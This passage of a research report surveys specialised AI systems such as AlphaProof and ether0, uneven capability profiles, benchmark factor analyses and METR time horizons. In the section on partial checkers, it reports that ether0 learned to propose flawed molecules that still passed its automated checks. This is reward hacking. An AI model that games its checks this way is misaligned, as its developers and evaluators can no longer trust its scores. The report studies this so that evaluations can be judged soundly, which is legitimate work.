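Many of these systems build on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself and became better than any person at all three. For each position, its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates how the game will end. A search program uses both to explore possible continuations, and the network then trains on the finished games. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge the play.

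*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to arithmetic. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The obvious way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying Strassen's method twice to 4×4 matrices takes 49 multiplications instead of 64.

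The AlphaTensor system plays a game that begins with a three-dimensional block of numbers representing the whole calculation. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the block and corresponds to one multiplication in the final method. The game ends when every number in the block is zero, which guarantees that the method is correct. The network loses one point for each move, so it learns to finish in as few moves as possible.

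AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, although it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. This saves only 4%, but the saving compounds when a computer applies the method repeatedly to larger matrices. It reaches about 19% for 1,024×1,024 matrices, which need five rounds. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the best known number of multiplications needed for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

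Fawzi and colleagues supplied much of what made this possible. They invented the game, chose which numbers the moves could use, designed the network around the symmetries of the problem, and created practice puzzles by working backwards from random solutions. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach with AlphaDev in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. They turned the search for a better sorting routine into a single-player game and found previously unknown routines.

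### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Proving theorems is harder to turn into a game, because every theorem is a new starting position and the system needs a very large supply of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language for mathematics with software that checks every step of a proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained it. They began with a network of 3 billion weights that had learned to predict code and mathematical text, and had it imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The main training then repeated four steps:

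1. **Translate.** A version of Google's general model Gemini turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. It translated 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems correctly. A wrong translation was still useful for practice, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever the statement happened to mean.
2. **Search.** The network proposed next steps for a proof and estimated how many more it would need. As in AlphaZero, a search program followed the most promising ones. If a step split the goal into several parts, the search had to prove them all and gave priority to the one that looked hardest.
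3. **Check.** Lean rejected invalid steps and verified each finished proof or disproof.
4. **Learn.** The network trained on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, while the software discarded failed attempts.

Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't make the steps of failed attempts less probable. But its choice of problems largely follows the p(1 − p) rule, giving priority to new problems and to those AlphaProof had solved in only some recent attempts. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's own AI chips), and the translation took another 100,000.

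AlphaProof can also train on a single hard problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variations on it, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then practises on these and the original problem, using the same loop. The variations form a ladder like those Huang and colleagues studied, but built for one problem. The table shows the gains from extra computing on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

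| Average computing per problem | Olympiad (without geometry) | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variations, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variations, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof's performance is uneven even within mathematics. With the most computing power, it solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. The translator was also worst at combinatorics, translating 33.3% of problems correctly compared with 81.3% in algebra, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good combinatorics problems to practise on. Alternatively, combinatorics problems could be harder both to translate and to prove.

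### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind submitted solutions from AlphaProof and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, for independent marking under the rules of the 2024 Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model trained on artificial geometry problems with a program that reasons by fixed rules. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the contest's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53% for its predecessor.

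AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold.

The systems worked under different conditions from the students, who had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof spent two to three days training on variations of each problem it solved. Experts also translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, but failed to translate one of the combinatorics problems on the first day. The score probably didn't depend on this help, because in a side experiment the automatic translator correctly translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved.

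Some problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. In its announcement, Google DeepMind credits AlphaProof with determining the answers, but Hubert and colleagues explain that Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each such problem. AlphaProof then disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

Only five students solved the hardest problem. AlphaProof solved it but failed on two problems that people found easier, so it gained its abilities in a different order than people do. This is fairly good evidence for claim 2, because the system met the medal standard set by the contest's organisers even though it could not hold a conversation or explain a proof in ordinary language.

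The result also fits one version of claim 3, in which a tool supplies a missing component. Olympiad contestants have to read the questions, but AlphaProof couldn't read one in ordinary language. It would have scored zero if tested alone on plain-English problems.

### AlphaEvolve and its scoring programs

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, improves computer programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts with a simple program written by the user. Gemini suggests changes to the code, and a second program from the user runs and scores each new version. The best versions go into a database, from which AlphaEvolve draws examples for Gemini to improve further. Gemini's weights never change, so this is a search for good solutions rather than reinforcement learning.

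AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Complex numbers include the real numbers, so this method applies far more widely than AlphaTensor's, which uses 47. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems, most of which involved finding an object that maximizes or minimizes some property. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

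Scoring programs for many mathematical problems are short, but writing a good one can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals and scoring so that the system would find valid solutions. Other groups can copy the method. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

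### A chemistry model that could no longer chat

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a chemistry model that the research organisation FutureHouse built from a general Mistral chat model with 24 billion weights. FutureHouse trained ether0 on 640,730 problems, such as predicting the product of a reaction or changing a molecule to make it dissolve more easily.

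The model first imitated 14,021 samples of reasoning based on DeepSeek-R1's work. R1 got fewer than 1% of the answers right on many tasks, so the researchers kept samples with wrong answers too. They then used GRPO to train seven specialist copies on different sets of tasks. Next, they trained a single model to imitate the specialists' correct answers and ran a final round of GRPO on all the tasks. At times, up to 90% of the groups of attempts in a batch contained only successes or only failures, so the researchers kept a list of problems that had recently produced mixed results and reused them in training.

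The model ether0 did better than the general models of the time and the average of four human experts on every kind of question that required writing out a molecule or reaction. The comparison with people is weak because the experts could use drawing software but could not search the internet or a chemical database, which a working chemist would do. On multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below OpenAI's o1 at 52.2%.

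The ether0 model also learned from relatively little data. After training on 46,000 reactions, it predicted the products of new ones correctly 70% of the time. A specialised program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions was right 64.1% of the time. The test questions came from the same collection as ether0's training data, which may have given ether0 an advantage, but the specialised program stayed below 30% when the researchers retrained it on that collection.

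In exchange, ether0 lost the original model's ability to chat and follow general instructions. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this loss to the intensive reinforcement learning. The imitation stages might be responsible instead, since imitation did far more damage to instruction-following in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Either way, ether0 is the best example here of targeted training that improved performance in one domain while weakening skills that usually accompany it. However, nobody had set a threshold for it to pass, as in most of the earlier experiments.

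### What the systems had and what people supplied

| System | Component skills it had | Companion skills it lacked | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Choosing moves, judging positions | Language, anything beyond board games | The rules |
| AlphaTensor | Choosing patterns to subtract, estimating how many remain | Language, other mathematics | The game, the symmetries, practice puzzles |
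| AlphaDev | Building sorting routines | Language, general programming | The game |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Suggesting useful extra points, reasoning by rules | Other mathematics | A formal version of each problem, the rules, artificial problems |
| AlphaProof | Writing steps in Lean, judging how much remains | Conversation, explaining proofs, Olympiad geometry | Lean and its library, practice problems, formal versions of the contest problems |
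| AlphaEvolve | Writing and revising programs | Few, because it uses general models | A scoring program, a starting program, a description of the goal |
| ether0 | Reading questions, writing molecules as text | Conversation, following general instructions, using tools | Practice problems with checks, another model's reasoning |

Each of these systems needed certain skills to reach its results, and when it lacked one, people or another program provided it. Companion skills mattered much less, as the small experiments on combining skills had also suggested. But these systems are weak evidence about what targeted training would do to a leading general model, because most of them never had broad abilities that training could improve or damage, and ether0 started from a fairly small model.

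### General models catch up in mathematics

Specialised systems didn't keep their lead for long. Matej Balog, who worked on both AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, told VentureBeat he was surprised that AlphaEvolve, the more general system, got better results (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*). AlphaEvolve's gains came from combining general models with a search, not from a general model alone.

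In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the time allowed to students. It therefore did not need the translators or the days of extra training that AlphaProof had used a year earlier.

Systems that use Lean improved as well. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several, including Aristotle, which combines a specialised proof-search model with reasoning in ordinary language. Aristotle also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Two others, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, whereas AlphaProof's best score on earlier Putnam problems was 56.1%.

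AI systems then improved on research-level problems, including those in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

These two figures come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some correct early answers may have been marked wrong. If Tier 4 had errors at about the same rate, they would explain less than half of the rise even if every one had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong.

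### Early sign or separate route

In mathematics, a specialised system's success looks like an early sign of what general models would soon do. AlphaProof's silver-medal result came a year before Gemini's gold, and both systems learned from large amounts of practice.

AlphaZero was better than any person at chess and Go years before language models could do school algebra reliably. Its network took in board positions and produced moves, so its skill had no obvious way to spread to other subjects. Fawzi and colleagues found some transfer in AlphaTensor, a system that searches for matrix multiplication algorithms. Training on matrices of one size helped it with other sizes, but that is transfer within a very small domain.

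The two routes are also becoming harder to separate. AlphaProof relied on Gemini to translate problems, guess answers and write variations. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, did not benefit from larger ones. A developer who wants expert results in one domain now has good reason to start with a general model, which would bring many related skills with it.

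The success of a specialised system is better evidence about the domain than about general ability. It shows that somebody has found a workable way to check answers and enough practice problems, and a developer can often use both to train a general model. It doesn't show how long that will take or which other skills will also improve. In the meantime, an evaluator who tests only general models would miss an expert ability that already exists in a specialised one.

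### When the checker is only partly right

The main objection to applying these results to dangerous abilities is that few hazardous domains have an exact checker and attempts that are easy to repeat. AlphaProof could attempt 80 million statements because Lean checks a proof without any laboratory, patient or live computer system. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's scope excludes tasks that require manual experiments. A biological procedure can take weeks to try, and no program can reliably predict whether it would work.

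But ether0 shows that an exact checker isn't always necessary. For about 29% of its training problems, the check relied partly on another trained model. One predicted how well a molecule would dissolve, and another predicted whether a proposed reaction would produce the right substance. For properties that no program could predict accurately, such as toxicity, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from existing measurements. These made up only about 2.5% of the problems, and ether0 did no better on them than o1. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this is partly because there were fewer of these questions and because their fixed answers left the model less to explore.

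Partial checkers also make cheating possible again. During training, ether0 began to propose molecules with undesirable features that still passed the checks. The researchers had to filter those answers out and later add a reward for better molecules. A high score on the solubility task shows only that ether0 can satisfy the program that predicts solubility. A chemist would still have to make the molecule and test it in water to check the prediction.

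Someone training a model for a hazardous task would face the same uncertainty, and a model that exploited errors in its checker might look much more dangerous than it was. The problem is smaller if the developer can occasionally run real experiments to correct the checker, and in computer security, where an attacker can test each attempt on a copy of the target.

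## Skill profiles of released models

After its training, ether0 could no longer chat, but a chemistry laboratory can manage without that ability. Companies that sell general models have good reason to prevent such losses because their customers want many abilities. Their models are still uneven, but estimates of how uneven depend on the method. Some researchers compare one model's scores on different tests, while others compare many models to see whether those that do well on one test also do well on the rest.

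### The jagged frontier

The usual word for this unevenness, "jagged", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group when GPT-4 was the strongest model available. About half worked through 18 product-development tasks, and the rest worked on a business problem using company figures and interviews. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts.

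In the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, finished tasks 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The researchers had chosen the business problem because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. On that problem, 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the guide. But the answers written with AI were rated more coherent, averaging 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with both GPT-4 and the guide, against 5.9 without AI.

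Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. The experiment measured people working with a model, not the model alone. Also, one deliberately chosen problem can show that a weakness exists, but not how common such weaknesses are.

Karpathy began using the phrase "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. O'Toole (2026) traces the wording in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Karpathy's example was that leading models could solve complex mathematics problems but got the answer wrong when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, replied three minutes later with a link to the experiment, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase before.

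Both phrases are older than o1, so the current wave of reinforcement learning can't have created the unevenness, though it may have changed which abilities are strongest. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Karpathy wrote that models "spike" in ability near the domains where RLVR is possible.

### Ten abilities scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller profile. It divides intelligence into ten broad abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. Each ability is worth ten points, and full marks mean that a model matches a well-educated adult.

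| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The mathematics score rose by six points, and the scores for three abilities didn't change. This fits claim 1 only loosely, because the reasoning and auditory processing scores rose by at least as much, and two models released more than two years apart differ in far more than their reinforcement learning. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't show how far above that level GPT-5's mathematics was.

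The score for storing memories is zero because a released model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The model therefore learns nothing lasting from a conversation unless the developer adds a separate memory system, and more training in mathematics would not change that.

The profile gives some support to claim 2, that a model can pass a threshold while companion skills stay low. GPT-5 met the adult standard in mathematics but scored less than half marks in visual processing and working memory. These abilities tend to be correlated in people, so a psychologist would expect someone with full marks in one to do fairly well in the others. However, on-the-spot reasoning, probably the closest companion skill to mathematics, had risen from zero to seven. That fits the earlier prediction that training should improve closely related skills more than distant ones.

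*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports that GPT-5's scores were also uneven within working memory: 100% for text, 50% for tasks that mix text, images or sound, 25% for images and zero for sound. This result doesn't support claim 3, because GPT-5 does its mathematics in text, where its working memory was perfect by this measure. The overall score of four out of ten would have misled an evaluator who used it as a component test. Working memory looks like a component of mathematics, since a person doing a long calculation has to keep intermediate results in mind, so the evaluator would have expected GPT-5 to struggle with mathematics.

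The same paper proposes combining scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so one very low score sharply lowers the result. GPT-5's working memory scores have an ordinary average of 43.8% but a geometric mean of 1.9%. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so the printed figure implies that the calculation replaced zero with 0.0001%. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 19%, so the penalty for uneven scores depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

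### Looking for a general factor

A model's score on one standard test usually predicts its scores on others rather well. Epoch AI calculated how similarly pairs of tests rank the models that have taken both, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. By contrast, The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that AI lacks the regularity found in people, in whom one skill often predicts similar ones.

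Researchers often summarise such patterns with principal component analysis. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a coding exam, and 5, 10, 15 and 20 on a test of reading diagrams. Researchers first rescale the scores so that both tests have the same average and spread. They plot each model as a point, with its coding score along one axis and its diagram score along the other. They then find the direction in which the points are most spread out, called the first component, and calculate the share of the total variance that lies along it. Here the four points form a straight line, so the share is 100%.

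Real scores are messier. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component holds

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance. For two tests that correlate at 0.8, that is 90%. For two unrelated tests it is still 50%, because some direction has to hold at least half. For five unrelated tests it is 20%. A percentage therefore means little without the number of tests behind it.

In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of mental tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Psychologists call this component general intelligence, or g, and have argued since 1904 about whether it is a real mental capacity or only a statistical summary. Krakauer looked for its equivalent in AI models released up to 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and Epoch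 AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* report similar analyses of many more models.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, release-date trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
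| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, September 2024 onwards | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

By the formula, a 75% share on ten tests corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.72, close to Epoch AI's median. Epoch AI's share is lower, but Epoch AI covers a wider variety of tests, including vision and computer use. It also had to estimate many missing scores from similar models' scores.

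### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and then weakened as companies began to specialise. The first component's share of the variance fell to 64% as reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 arrived. The timing makes the drop look dramatic, but it rests on four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test it statistically. He tested the earlier periods by shuffling the scores to destroy any real relationship between the tests. With seven models and four tests, the first component's share was 64% or more in 5% of the shuffled sets. Chance would produce such a figure even more often with four models.

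The fall from 92% to 77% on five tests has better support, with seven models in each period. But both periods ended before the current wave of reinforcement learning had properly begun, so that wave can't have caused the fall. Krakauer says release timing can't explain it either, because models within a period came out close together, but this is less true of the first period, which lasted 13 months, than of the second, which lasted six. Scores on competition mathematics were rising by about 34 points a year, so a longer period would make the tests look more closely related. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between periods, which left the later models less room to differ.

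Krakauer also subtracted the first component, after which seven of the ten pairs of tests had a negative correlation, and the average over all ten was −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which gaining one ability partly weakens another, but the subtraction alone produces nearly the same result. Since the first component weights the five tests almost equally, removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on another. With five tests of equal spread, this gives an average correlation of −0.25 even if gaining one ability never weakens another.

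Scores on competition mathematics still correlated positively with scores on graduate-level science questions, as did scores on school arithmetic with scores on writing short Python functions. So there seem to be groups of related skills beyond the general factor, roughly as the transfer experiments would suggest.

### One number for each model

Epoch AI uses the general factor to build its Capabilities Index, which gives every model a single score even when models have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that

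score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit the known results, which in this study were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

On the original scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5. The public index uses larger numbers, and Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167.

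A capability spike would appear as a score far from the prediction. Ho and colleagues found some modest deviations. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

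Epoch AI's component analysis found a similar pattern. Its second component, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests of long practical tasks and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. Some negative weights were inevitable, because the first component's weights were all positive and the second had to be independent of it. But the method didn't determine which tests would get them, or that one company's models would cluster together.

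The article gives two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its Claude models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which the article treats as slight evidence for the contingent world.

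An easy test is useful as a warning only if the easy skill and the dangerous one stay linked. A deep link would hold whatever the developer trained on, while a contingent one would last only as long as developers kept working to improve both skills. The transfer experiments suggest something in between, since practice in one subject improved some others but not all.

A single scale works even less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. An extension of the index from August 2026 therefore uses four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores considerably better than a single scale did.

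By this measure, the best models had surpassed every group of human experts in scientific knowledge and reasoning. The best recorded model score on GPQA Diamond was 94.6%, compared with 81.2% for experts in the field. On long practical tasks, the models did about as well as a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below experts. These estimates are based on little data, since only 6% of the possible pairings of a test with a model or person had a score. The four scales became stable only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of ten runs put the best models below the average person on puzzles.

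### What a high correlation can hide

The four imaginary models show how a strong general factor can coexist with a jagged profile. Their coding and diagram scores correlate perfectly, so the first component explains all the variance. But if the threshold for coding is 70, the best model passes it with a score of 80 while reading only 20% of the diagrams correctly. Principal component analysis first subtracts each test's average, so it can't detect a weakness that every model shares. Comparing the models' scores with human scores revealed such a weakness because people don't share it.

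A test that every model fails drops out of the analysis, because scores that don't vary can't be correlated with anything. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude from the strong factor they found that many of the standard tests measure the same thing. Their own image-based pattern puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of the standard tests, although the comparison covered at most ten models.

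Selection can also make models look more uneven than they are. Epoch AI suspects that tests attract extra attention when the best models do badly on them. People are also more likely to write about an unusual failure than about the thousands of easy questions that a model gets right.

Release dates push the correlations up because later models tend to be larger and better trained, so they usually beat older ones on almost any test. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely related in children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age, but teaching a child more words won't make the child taller. Epoch AI warns about this effect of release dates and gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from 2019 to 2025.

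Removing the trend over time reduced the first component in Krakauer's data from 90% to 77% of the variance, so release dates explain only part of it. Models that scored well for their release date on one test still tended to do so on others. These models might share a useful underlying ability, or their developers might have been able to afford to train for everything. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare each model before and after training on one domain, as the controlled experiments did.

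Even an accurate correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty about an individual model. If two tests correlate at 0.73, knowing the score on one reduces the typical error in predicting the other by only about a third, to 68% of the original (√(1 − r²)). That is enough to rank models roughly, but not to rule out an unexpected strength in one of them.

In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) gave 30 versions of 19 models two very similar tasks, which asked for as many different ideas as possible on general questions and on scientific ones. Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.76, but the models ranked differently on each. OpenAI's models improved at general questions while levelling off at scientific ones, and Anthropic's were relatively better at science.

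Mathur and colleagues also report that stronger models' scores varied more from question to question. The scoring may explain much of this. A model's score is the number of ideas it gives before its first repetitive or incoherent one. If a model has the same chance of failing at every idea, its scores will vary by about as much as their average. A stronger model would then show a wider range of scores even if it were equally good at every question.

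### How long a gap lasts

GPT-5's profile is now a year old, and some gaps have narrowed quickly since. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a best score of 0.5% among the AI models available when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

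GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with different surrounding software, which used OpenAI's own features to manage the model's record of what it had seen and done. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. By either score, most of the gap closed in about six months. How much remains depends on whether an evaluator counts the software as part of the system, though in practice users get the model and software together.

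If a companion skill improves six months after the dangerous one, testing for it gives no advance warning, even though the delay is short. Because lagging skills have improved quickly, evaluators should be careful about treating last year's weakness as a fixed property of language models.

### Hard tasks solved, easy ones failed

Three documented failures come close to supporting the second or third claim. Karpathy's question about 9.11 and 9.9 doesn't establish claim 3, though it may look like the strongest case because much of mathematics involves comparing decimals. It is one wording of one question, and claim 3 requires a failure that persists across several wordings. A model might know how to compare decimals but misread the question, because 9.11 would come after 9.9 if the numbers were dates or software versions.

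*The Jagged Peaks and Valleys of AI Intelligence* repeats an example from a New York Times opinion piece. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but struggled with whether to walk or drive a car to a repair shop 50 metres away. This is a possible example of claim 2, because everyday planning is a skill that strong contestants have but the contest doesn't require. However, the organisers set the medal cutoffs only after marking the papers, so the threshold wasn't fixed beforehand. This second-hand account also doesn't establish that the version of Gemini behind Google's result answered the question about the car, and one odd question is weak evidence about everyday planning in general.

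Haznitrama and colleagues provide the best-documented case. In one of their tests, a token is hidden in one of several boxes. The player opens boxes until the token turns up, and the token then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. The score, from 0 to 1, falls when the player misses tokens or opens boxes that can't contain one. Models saw a complete record of their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember anything.

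GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Eleven people averaged 0.88 on the harder image version and 0.96 on the easier one without seeing any record of their moves. GPT-5 could evidently keep track of the boxes, so it probably had trouble reading the pictures. This fits claim 2 fairly well, since by Hendrycks and colleagues' measure GPT-5 had reached the adult standard in mathematics while still doing worse than people at a simple visual search. It doesn't fit claim 3, because mathematics written as text doesn't require reading pictures.

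One wrong answer on this test also proves little. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easier image version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs. A single run could have made the model look either very bad or quite good at the task.

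## Task-length measurements by domain

GPT-5's 0.631 on the box-opening test and its full marks in mathematics are on different scales, so we can't use them to measure how much further ahead the model is in mathematics. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares different kinds of work on one scale, by the time each task takes a person. If a model can usually finish hour-long programming tasks but only two-minute tasks on a computer screen, the gap is 30-fold.

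### How a time horizon is calculated

A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mainly in programming and machine learning, and timed professionals on most of them. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, while an eight-hour task involves making a program that tests trading strategies run much faster.

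Each model attempted every task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to its results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses in its index. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%.

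On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6 with logarithms to base 2, so each doubling in task length divides a model's odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes would complete 77% of 25-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks. It would reach 80% success, or odds of four to one, on tasks about five times shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which agrees with this estimate.

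A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Horizons on these tasks rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On average, they doubled every 207 days.

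### Nine benchmarks on one scale

Those results covered only software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using scores others had published.

If a benchmark reports results for each question or difficulty level, researchers can fit both h and β. Many benchmarks report only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. In those cases METR assumed β was 0.6 and searched for the horizon h that would produce the published score.

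This shortcut can produce large errors. Suppose every task in a test takes ten minutes and a model scores 90%. With β at 0.6, the formula extrapolates to a horizon of 127 minutes. If β were really 1.2, the horizon would be 36 minutes. When METR tried the shortcut on the programming test LiveCodeBench, where the true β is much higher than 0.6, the result exaggerated the best models' lead.

Some of the human times are rough estimates too. For LiveCodeBench, a METR researcher assigned 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar ones had taken him when preparing for job interviews.

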